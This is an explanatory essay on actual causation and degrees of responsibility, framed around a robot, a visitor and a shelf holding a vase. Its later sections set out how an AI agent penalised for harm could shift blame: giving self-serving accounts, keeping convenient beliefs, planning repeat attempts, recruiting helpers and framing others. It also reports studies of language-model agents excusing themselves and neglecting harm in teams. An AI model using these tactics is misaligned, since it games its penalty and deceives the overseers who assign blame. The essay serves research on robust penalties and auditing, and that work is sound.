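The verdict also depends on which values a variable can take. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* describes two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and 80 would be enough to kill the fish. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, B is not a cause of the deaths if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause, because if A had dumped 50, the fish would have died only if B added its 60. The 2015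 version avoids making the verdict on B depend on an option that A never took, since it never changes the amount A dumped.

Degrees of responsibility are just as sensitive to the choice of variables. In one of Halpern's examples, two voters control blocks of 8 and 3 votes, and both support the winner. If blocks can't be split in the model, the smaller voter has degree 0. If they can, the larger voter might have split 4 to 4, which would have made the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter has degree 1/2. The smaller voter would still have degree 1/2 with one vote to the other's 1,000. Halpern suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make the smaller voter decisive, which gives 3/8 for blocks of 8 and 3.

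Only endogenous variables can be causes, and a contingency can change only endogenous variables. Oxygen therefore can't cause a fire in a model that takes it as given. A worse problem arises if the designer of the shelf model treats the visitor as part of the background and writes F = R or U₂. No contingency can then remove the visitor's push, so only the but-for test is left. The vase falls whatever the robot does, so the robot's push is not a cause under any version of the definition.

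Here are the results for the original measure when everyone pushes:

| Variables besides R and F | Order of pushes | Robot's degree | Robot's points for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Any | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| V, RT, VT | Robot first | 1 | 5 |
| V, RT, VT | Visitor first | 0 | 10 |
| V, VA | Together | 1 | 5 |
| V₁, V₂, V₃ | Together | 1/4 | 8.75 |
| V₁, V₂, V₃, V | Together | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| None (visitor exogenous) | Together | 0 | 10 |

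Ranking worlds by how normal they are gives the modeller still more freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock warn that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world that could support the claim. They list four things that might justify a ranking: how often something happens, moral judgments, the policies of institutions, and how a part or an organ is supposed to function. In one experiment they cite, a department allowed its assistants to take pens but did not allow its professors to. People were more likely to call a professor's taking a pen a cause than an assistant's.

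These grounds can conflict. Suppose the rules forbid robots to push the shelf, but they push it most days anyway. One day a robot pushes it and the vase falls. To show that the push was a cause, we have to consider the world in which the robot kept still. That world is more normal than the actual one if we judge by the rules, so the push is a cause, but it is less normal if we judge by frequency, in which case the push is not a cause. If a designer ranked worlds by frequency alone, a harmful action would not count as a cause once robots did it often enough.

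We can also use normality more mildly, to grade causes instead of excluding them. We rank each cause by the most normal world that shows it to be a cause, so a claim that relies on an unusual comparison is weaker but not ruled out.

### Can the verdict keep changing?

If one extra variable can change the verdict, another might change it back. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, studies this for additions that leave our earlier knowledge intact. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if it has the same contexts and all the old variables, and every intervention on old variables has the same effect on the other old variables in both models. Adding RT and VT is conservative, because any setting of R and V gives the same F as before. Replacing V with three pushes is not conservative, because it removes V.

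Even with this restriction, the verdict under the 2005 version can keep alternating as we add variables. Halpern proves this with an abstract construction, but we can also build an example in the storeroom. The robot lays a cushion under the shelf, nobody pushes, and the vase survives. Is the cushion a cause of its survival?

1. The model has variables only for the cushion and the vase. Nobody pushes in any context, so the vase survives with or without the cushion. **No.**
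2. We add a variable for whether the visitor pushes. If the visitor had pushed, only the cushion would have saved the vase. **Yes.**
3. We add a variable for whether the cushion catches a vase the visitor has pushed. It actually catches nothing. AC2(b) lets us return this variable to its actual value under the contingency, and the vase then breaks despite the cushion. **No.**
4. We add a variable for whether a second visitor pushes. **Yes.**

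We can continue like this for as long as we can think of new visitors.

Halpern calls the result disconcerting but doubts that it matters much in practice, because we would probably have already noticed a new variable that was relevant in ordinary circumstances. To make this precise, Halpern assumes that a world where a new variable departs from its equation is never as normal as the actual world. Nobody pushes in the cushion's context, so the contingency in step 2 is not as normal as the actual world, and the answer stays "no".

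Under this assumption, Halpern proves that a conservative extension can't turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause. It can only do the reverse, as it does for Billy's throw when we record whose rock hits the bottle. A combination of events can change from a non-cause into a cause, but only once. This happens when a new variable stops one of the events from being a cause by itself, so that AC3 no longer excludes the combination. Nothing that stops being a cause can become one again.

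Halpern concedes that the assumption is strong. To show that Suzy's throw shattered the bottle, the 2005 version can use a world in which neither child throws, although both throw in the actual context. This argument would fail if all variables had to follow their equations. The assumption is more plausible when it covers only new variables, since we usually leave things out of a model because they were as we expected.

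These theorems concern the 2005 version, and the 2015 version behaves differently. To show that a single event is a cause under the 2015 version, we intervene on variables already in the model, and a conservative extension preserves the result of every such intervention. Without a normality condition, a single event that is a cause therefore remains one, but an event that is not a cause by itself can become one, as when the robot's earlier push goes from part of a cause to a whole cause.

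Halpern's normality assumption would also prevent that change, but it gives a bad result in the shelf example. To show that the earlier push is a whole cause, we hold VT at 0 in a world where its equation makes it 1. If that world is too abnormal, the robot's push is again only part of a cause, and the visitor's push becomes part of a cause too, even though it came too late to do anything.

### Rules for a good model

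Halpern and Hitchcock give grounds for criticising a model but no method for building one. Most of their rules prevent equations from giving wrong or meaningless answers when we intervene on a variable.

Different variables should be logically independent. A model shouldn't have one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says it loudly, because she can't do the second without the first. But the values of a single variable should exclude one another. A variable with only the values "the robot toppled it" and "the visitor toppled it" leaves out the cases where both did or neither did, so no contingency would make the fall depend on the robot's push.

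The number of values a variable needs depends on the rest of the model. If a stuck door opens only when someone pushes hard, two values for the push are enough. If any push also sets off an alarm, we need three: no push, an ordinary push and a hard one.

Events at different times need separate variables. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a careless camper who will visit a forest in June unless it burns in May, and whose campfire will burn it down. With one variable for the fire, the camper goes exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when the camper goes, so the equations have no solution. Separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June remove the contradiction.

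Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding variables until the verdict stops changing. If it never does, a lawyer can fairly object to any of the models. They also suspect that adding a variable along an existing causal path, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, won't change the verdict. A variable that creates a new path is more likely to change it. VT creates a new path, because the robot's push now also affects the vase by preventing the visitor's push from toppling it.

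Halpern adds that a model should describe the mechanism, especially when there could be more than one. An example from the philosopher Brad Weslake shows why this is hard. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights when at least two switches match. The first switch is at 1 and the others are at −1, so the first seems irrelevant. With three switches and three positions, this is equivalent to saying that the lamp lights when at least one position is unused. Under that description, the first switch seems to help by not being in position 0. It is a cause if we add variables for unused positions, but not if we add variables for matching switches.

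We could not determine which variables to add by experimenting on the switches and the lamp. If the variables correspond to parts of the circuit, we can test those parts. But Halpern also allows variables that have no physical counterpart and only structure the modeller's account, and then the verdict depends on the modeller's judgment.

### Is there a right model?

Ned Hall objects that this goes too far. Suppose the robot pushes one shelf and the visitor another, and a vase falls from each. In the obvious model, each push causes one fall. Now suppose we keep V, the variable for the visitor's push, but replace the variable for the robot's push with X, which is 1 if the robot and the visitor do the same thing and 0 otherwise. X and V together determine whether the robot pushed, so we can still write an equation for the robot's vase: it falls if X and V are equal. But if we hold X at 1 and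 remove the visitor's push, the robot's vase stays up, so in the new model the visitor's push is a but-for cause of the damage the robot did. Hall calls the verdict in the matching case he discusses "plainly silly", even granting that causal claims are relative to a model.

Halpern replies that the same equations could describe a different situation. Suppose pollsters learn Edward's preference directly, and a friend tells them that Betty's is the same. They combine the two reports to record Betty's answer, so the report about Edward is a cause of what they record for Betty. The equations fit this situation but not the storeroom, where stopping the visitor would leave the first vase broken. The model with X predicts the opposite. Halpern agrees that the verdict is silly if the obvious model is the right one.

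McDonald (2022), in *Apt Causal Models and The Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. For example, the equation F = R or V is accurate if we consider only cases where the shelf is loose, but not if we include cases where someone has bolted it to the wall. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald concludes that any analysis based on causal models makes causation a relation between a cause, an effect and some third thing.

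McDonald's dissertation, *Actual Causation* (2022), argues that counterfactuals read from causal models also depend on which models are apt, meaning suitable for the purpose. If so, simpler tests like the but-for test and the inaction baseline depend on this too.

Philosophers also disagree about whether norms belong in the theory. The equation for the shelf, F = R or V, has the same form as the one for the unpoisoned coffee, in which Victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. Most people count a push as a cause of the fall but don't count the antidote as a cause of survival. A definition that uses only the equations has to treat the push and the antidote alike. Halpern and Hitchcock use normality to distinguish them. Another solution is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Since there is no poison to neutralise, the antidote no longer counts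 as a cause.

Halpern reports that Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer use such examples to argue that a theory of causation doesn't need normality. Halpern disagrees, because people do take norms into account and nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace them. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald notes that people with realist sympathies have reason to resist adding norms, and proposes a new principle for when a model is apt.

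A theory might instead give the same verdict in every correct model. Gallow (2017), in *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*, proposes one that distinguishes default from deviant values, although McDonald classes Gallow's later work with the theories that bring in norms. Any such theory must account for the shelf case. The model F = R or V correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on the pushes, and it treats the robot and the visitor alike. If their pushes are equally deviant, the model cannot show that only the earlier one was a cause. A defender of the theory must either reject the model as incomplete, which requires a rule about which variables to include, or deny that the order of the pushes matters.

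### When a coarse model is enough

Research on causal abstraction studies when a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. The usual requirement is that intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention in the simple model. A conservative extension is a special case in which summarising means leaving out the extra variables.

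This requirement is enough for planning, since both models then predict the same effects for corresponding actions. It also preserves but-for verdicts about the variables they share, but not every verdict about actual causation. The shelf model without RT and VT meets the requirement, but it can't show which push toppled the vase. The requirement preserves degrees of responsibility even less reliably. Merging the visitor's three pushes into one variable leaves every prediction about the vase unchanged but raises the robot's degree of responsibility from 1/4 to 1/2.

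A designer can therefore safely use a coarse model when an action passes the but-for test. If the action fails the test, the designer must check whether a backup or another sufficient cause was present, and whether the model has variables that distinguish these cases.

### Models that nobody labelled

Many AI agents learn a model of their surroundings from data. Training rewards accurate predictions, and nobody labels the variables the model uses internally. Such a model might store "the visitor pushes" and "the robot and the visitor do the same thing" instead of one variable for each push. If the agent has only watched the storeroom, both versions predict equally well. Intervening would reveal the error in Hall's version, but it would not settle every choice of variables, as the lamp example shows.

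The number of variables can also distort the robot's degree of responsibility. Suppose a neural network records the visitor's push in 99 internal units, any one of which is enough for it to predict that the vase will fall. If we treat each unit as a variable, the robot's degree is 1/100. If the network treats the visitor as background noise, the robot's degree is 0. Neither figure reflects anything the robot did. The network could also learn how often events happen, but it could not infer the robot's duties from frequencies alone.

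Halpern likewise thinks causal analysis will be hard to automate without a principled way to add variables. When researchers used the theory to explain software errors, they took the variables from the program's specification. In Herlau's forest and Du and Chen's Audita, people also decided what the variables would represent.

A designer can do the same for a learning agent by keeping two models. The agent plans with its learned model, while a smaller model with variables chosen by people determines its penalty. These variables should include each agent's action and whatever shows which action took effect. The designer still has to connect them to the agent's sensors, and an agent that can influence that connection may be able to lower its penalty.

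Before using the smaller model, the designer can add plausible variables one at a time and check whether the robot's degree of responsibility changes. The model F = R or V would fail this check, because adding a variable for which push toppled the vase changes the robot's degree from 1/2 to either 1 or 0.

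## Can an agent shift blame by choosing or influencing the model?

An agent that can influence how its designer determines causes may be able to lower its penalty without breaking fewer vases. It could describe events in the way that assigns it the least responsibility, or hold beliefs under which it expects to bear little. It could also act so that the outcome really does depend on someone else, in which case even a perfect causal model would assign it less responsibility.

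The argument that these incentives exist rests mostly on the definitions. Researchers have observed related behaviour in language models, but nobody in those studies penalised the models for what they caused.

### Choosing the description

If the robot could choose the model for the case where it and the visitor push the shelf together, it would treat the visitor as background, which reduces the robot's degree of responsibility to 0. The resulting equation, F = R or U₂, still correctly predicts when the vase falls, so checking the model for false statements wouldn't reveal a problem.

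The agent could also reduce its blame by splitting the visitor's push into several variables. Du and Chen guard against one version of this in Audita, their system that uses signed messages to attribute failures. They prove that a party's grade doesn't depend on how it divides its own output among messages.

Agents seldom supply the equations of a causal model, but they often supply the account of what went wrong. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six language-model agents each handle one step and file a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps. An agent that noticed a problem described it and named the step it suspected. A different language model then read the reports and judged which step was the source.

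In 95% of cases, this auditor chose a step that some agent had suggested. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and none of them had suggested the true step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% when it read the original documents instead. Deleting the clause that named a suspect, but keeping the agents' observations, raised the 4.1% to 45.2%. Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the clause when no agent had suggested the true step.

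False accusations also misled the auditor. It accused nobody in the 7,996 defect-free runs where every agent stayed silent, but where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with one model's agents and 62.6% with another's.

The agents in this experiment had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Arslan observed that an auditor tends to repeat the account it receives. The experiment did not test whether an agent facing a penalty would learn to exploit this, though it is natural to infer that it would.

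### Keeping convenient beliefs

The degree of blame depends on how likely the agent thinks each situation is. Suppose the visitor is certain to push, and the robot doesn't know whether the visitor's push will coincide with its own or come first. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the pushes coincide and 0 if the visitor has already toppled the vase. If the robot gives probability p to the pushes coinciding, then:

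degree of blame = p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 0 = p/2

With a 5-point penalty, the robot earns 10 − 2.5p by pushing and 9 by going round, so it pushes whenever p is below 0.4.

Suppose the pushes would in fact coincide 80% of the time. A robot with accurate beliefs would earn 8 points by pushing, so it goes round. A robot that puts the chance at 30% earns 9.25 by pushing, and one that is certain the visitor comes first earns the full 10. Only the robot's beliefs differ between these cases.

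Such a robot has no reason, by its own reckoning, to avoid finding out the truth. Suppose it can glance at the visitor, without losing any points, and learn whether the pushes will coincide. If it looks, the robot that puts the chance at 30% expects to go round 30% of the time and push 70% of the time, for an average of 9.7 points. It expects 9.25 if it doesn't look.

Training responds to what the robot actually earns, so it can favour ignorance anyway. Because the pushes coincide 80% of the time, a robot that looks earns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2 points on average, while one that never looks and keeps its mistaken belief earns 9.25. If training can adjust the robot's beliefs as well as its behaviour, it will move them towards whatever lowers the penalty, even if the robot doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

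This problem arises only when the designer computes blame from the robot's own beliefs. If the penalty instead uses the degree of responsibility, calculated after the event, the mistaken robot loses 2 points on average by pushing, and training teaches it to go round. But this penalty treats a careless robot the same as an unlucky one.

### Making someone else pivotal

An agent can also change who is responsible by changing the facts. Jiang and Naumov describe an accident in which Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and the lorry behind him, too heavy to stop in time, hit his car. By their definition the uncle is responsible, because he could have prevented the collision by driving on. Once he had braked, the lorry driver could not have prevented it by either braking or continuing, and so is not responsible.

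That verdict takes the situation at the yellow light as given. If the lorry had been following too closely, its driver had already helped to create a situation in which only the uncle could prevent a crash. In a model with a variable for the lorry's distance, the driver would also bear some responsibility. Jiang and Naumov's model can't include both the driver's choice of distance and the later choice at the light, because each agent in it acts only once.

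An agent can also lower its degree of responsibility by planning to do the harm again. The standard measure, in the form that also counts variables held fixed, gives an agent a degree of m/k, where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and the contingency together. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou and colleagues apply this measure to an assassin who poisons a victim's water on the first of two visits.

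If the assassin would have done nothing on the second visit, preventing the first poisoning saves the victim. Both m and k are 1, so the degree of responsibility is 1. If the assassin would have poisoned any clean water on the second visit, we must also hold fixed the fact that no second poisoning took place, so k is 2 and the degree is 1/2. The more determined assassin therefore gets half as much responsibility for doing the same thing with the same result.

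The same arithmetic reduces the penalty for a robot that would keep trying. If the robot would push up to five more times until the vase fell, its degree of responsibility for a successful first push is 1/6. Its penalty is then about 0.83 points, and pushing earns it 9.17 points, so it pushes. A robot that would have tried only once loses the full 5 points, so it goes round. Chockler and Halpern's original measure avoids this result because it counts only variables whose values we change, and the later pushes don't count because they never happened.

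Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the gain by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency towards k. They then take a weighted average over all the ways of showing that the agent's actions were a cause. Both assassins now have degree 1 and both robots lose 5 points, because further mistakes that an agent plans for itself no longer lower its degree of responsibility.

The protection covers only the agent's own actions, so an agent can still lower its penalty by recruiting a helper as a backup. Suppose the robot posts a helper that will push if the vase is still standing, and then topples the vase itself. We can save the vase by changing the robot's two choices, which gives a degree of 1. We can also save it by stopping the robot's push and keeping the helper still, which gives 1/2 because the helper's action counts in k. With equal weights, the robot's degree is 3/4, and its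 penalty falls from 5 points to 3.75.

### What a signed record can prove

Du and Chen study the most direct form of blame-shifting, in which insiders deliberately make an innocent party the cause of a harm. The insiders sign their messages honestly and forge nothing, but they arrange their own conduct so that the harm depends on the innocent party's ordinary behaviour, or so that only the innocent party could have prevented it. The innocent party is then a but-for cause, and replaying the incident confirms this. Better record-keeping therefore cannot stop insiders from making an innocent party causally involved.

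However, they can't make another party culpable, because in Audita culpability also requires a broken duty. Whether a party broke a duty must depend only on its own signed messages and the inputs it acted on, not on another party's accusation. A party that kept its duties therefore can't be culpable, whatever the others do. This theorem is true almost by definition, since nobody can break a duty on someone else's behalf, and how well it protects a party depends on how good the duties are.

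Before any incident, each party registers a reference policy that complies with its duties. Suppose some parties depart from their policies, and this raises the causal involvement of a party that followed the rules. Du and Chen's tracing theorem proves that these departures are an actual cause of the innocent party's having become pivotal. If we rerun the incident with the registered conduct restored, the increase disappears. Audita can therefore identify the parties who shifted the blame and grade each one's responsibility for the shift from 0 to 1, as it does for the harm itself.

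An agent can't defeat the tracing by adding irrelevant departures, because they don't lower anyone's degree of responsibility. A party whose departure broke no duty can't be culpable for the framing. Destroying evidence doesn't fully clear an agent either, because the record still shows that a message is missing and who wrote it.

In 600 simulated incidents, insiders always raised an innocent party's involvement to 1, but Audita never found that party culpable and always identified the insider. In 330 further trials designed to misdirect the tracing, it always identified the real attacker. These tests check the software more than the idea, because the theorems already guarantee the results when their assumptions hold.

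There are three assumptions:

- Investigators can run the whole system again exactly. With models that a provider hosts, they often can't, and a re-run then gives only statistical support.
- The parties influence one another only through the recorded channel. An auditor can't see influence that takes another route.
- Nobody steals a signing key, although the people and agents who hold the keys may be as malicious as they like.

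Du and Chen also prove that, wherever a rule-following party can make an honest mistake, no standard lets an auditor who sees only the record both clear everyone who kept their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused the harm. To do both, the auditor would have to know which outputs were right, which means solving the original task. An agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer while formally meeting its duties could therefore pass for one that made a mistake.

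An impact penalty could be based on involvement or on culpability, and both have drawbacks. If it is based on degree of responsibility, which measures involvement, a framed robot loses the full 5 points even if it kept every rule, which gives it a reason to keep other people and agents away. A penalty for culpability alone would remove that reason, but it would apply only where somebody had written a duty, and an impact penalty is meant to cover changes that nobody anticipated.

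### What language models do

There is evidence that trained systems favour themselves when they assign blame, but it is uneven. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 200 accounts of failures that either the agent or its circumstances could explain. They asked each model to judge every failure twice, once as the agent that had acted and once as an outside reviewer.

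In 5–31% of cases, depending on the model and the setting, a model blamed circumstances when judging as the agent but blamed the agent when judging as the reviewer. The opposite switch happened in 1–10% of cases. When a failure involved a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of 100 cases, so the models weren't lenient towards agents in general.

Li and colleagues then trained a small model on failures with known causes, partly by rewarding correct attributions. On financial questions, the model made the self-excusing switch in 5.4% of cases, compared with 16.8% for a version trained without that reward. So training can change how a model assigns blame. Reducing a model's penalty whenever it blamed something else might make the switch more common, but they didn't test this.

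Two other studies suggest the same. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found across ten models that a model tends to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as the model's own earlier output. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents made joint decisions and then divided the credit or blame. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents claimed 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, less than half the gap of 0.081 in people. All of these agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B.

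Apparent self-protection can also have an innocent explanation. In Arslan's supply chain, with a different company at each of the six steps, GPT-4.1 Mini agents correctly traced 37.2% of the faults that began at other companies but only 6.1% of those that began at their own. An agent at the faulty step sees the defect in the material it receives, so it looks further back for the source. When Arslan compared agents at the same position, ownership made no difference. The main test also didn't support Arslan's prediction that telling agents they shared responsibility would discourage them from reporting faults, and more so in longer chains.

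Agents in teams sometimes neglect harms they would have dealt with alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found this kind of gap in a set of 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch nearly every case and keep costs low. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

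With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for much less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender, where Mythos Preview's 3-point gap was the smallest of any model.

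Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents fail to act in a team when they would have acted alone. Jiang and Naumov instead use "diffusion" for a fact about who could have prevented an outcome. The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues suggests that agents may leave harm for others to deal with even without a penalty that shrinks as more of them take part. It doesn't test a causal penalty, because no agent lost reward for what it caused and none had a causal model to manipulate.

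### Remedies and their costs

The most direct protection against a self-serving description is to have the designer or a third party choose the model's variables before the agent acts. But the model will cover only what its author thought of, and the agent may still influence the reports that supply the facts.

An auditor can reduce that influence by reading the agents' observations without their conclusions, but this loses information when the conclusions are right. In Arslan's main experiment with GPT-4.1 Mini agents, hiding which step the agents suspected raised accuracy by 41.2 points when they were wrong and lowered it by 14.7 when they were right. On those figures, hiding the agents' conclusions helps overall if more than about a quarter of them are wrong. In a second simulation, which modelled software delivery, hiding correct conclusions did not clearly lower accuracy.

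The designer can guard against convenient beliefs by computing blame from what the agent should have believed. If the robot should have believed there was an 80% chance of the pushes coinciding, it loses 2 points by pushing, whatever it actually believes. Someone then has to decide which checks the robot should have made, as a court does for the doctor who never looked up a drug's side effects.

The standard also fails when the robot knows more than whoever set it. Suppose the standard assigns a 30% probability to the pushes coinciding, but the robot has seen the visitor and knows they will. It can push and earn 9.25 points. The designer could calculate blame from both the standard and the robot's own beliefs and use the higher figure, but that would penalize a robot for wrongly expecting to cause harm. In Chockler and Halpern's firing squad, a marksman who is wrongly certain he has the live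 bullets has degree of blame 1, although his shot harms nobody.

The designer can also train the predictive model only for accuracy and let the penalty affect only the robot's choices. Training then can't directly lower the penalty by distorting the model. But the robot still chooses where to look, so it can avoid giving the model observations that would raise its blame.

Since several causal models can fit the same data, the designer could instead consult more than one, but must then decide how to combine them. Suppose the robot and the visitor push together, and three models give the robot degrees of 1/2, 1/4 and 0. The last column shows what happens if the robot manages to add one more model in which its degree is 0:

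| Degree used for the penalty | Points for pushing, three models | Points after adding a model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 8.75 | 9.06 |
| Highest | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The robot gets 9 points for going round. If the penalty applies only when every model finds the robot responsible, a single model that doesn't is enough to let it push without penalty. Using the average degree of responsibility across the models deters it at first, but adding one more favourable model reverses the result. Only using the highest degree prevents the robot from avoiding the penalty by adding favourable models, but this penalises it too heavily in other cases. If any of the models counts failing to catch the vase as a cause, a robot that goes round while the visitor breaks the vase loses 5 points, and locking the visitor out becomes worthwhile again.

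Explicit duties have the most experimental support, at least as a way of getting agents to act. The most reliable remedy in Srinivasan and colleagues' study was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought the teams back to the range of the single agents on the sepsis task, and close to it on the recommender for every model but one. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task.

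Duties make it harder for an agent to shift blame for a harm to someone else, and they prevent insiders from making a rule-following party culpable. But they also give whoever writes them influence over who is blamed. Audita's verdicts on culpability often change with the standard of duty, so an agent that can influence its own list of duties has little need to manipulate the causal model.
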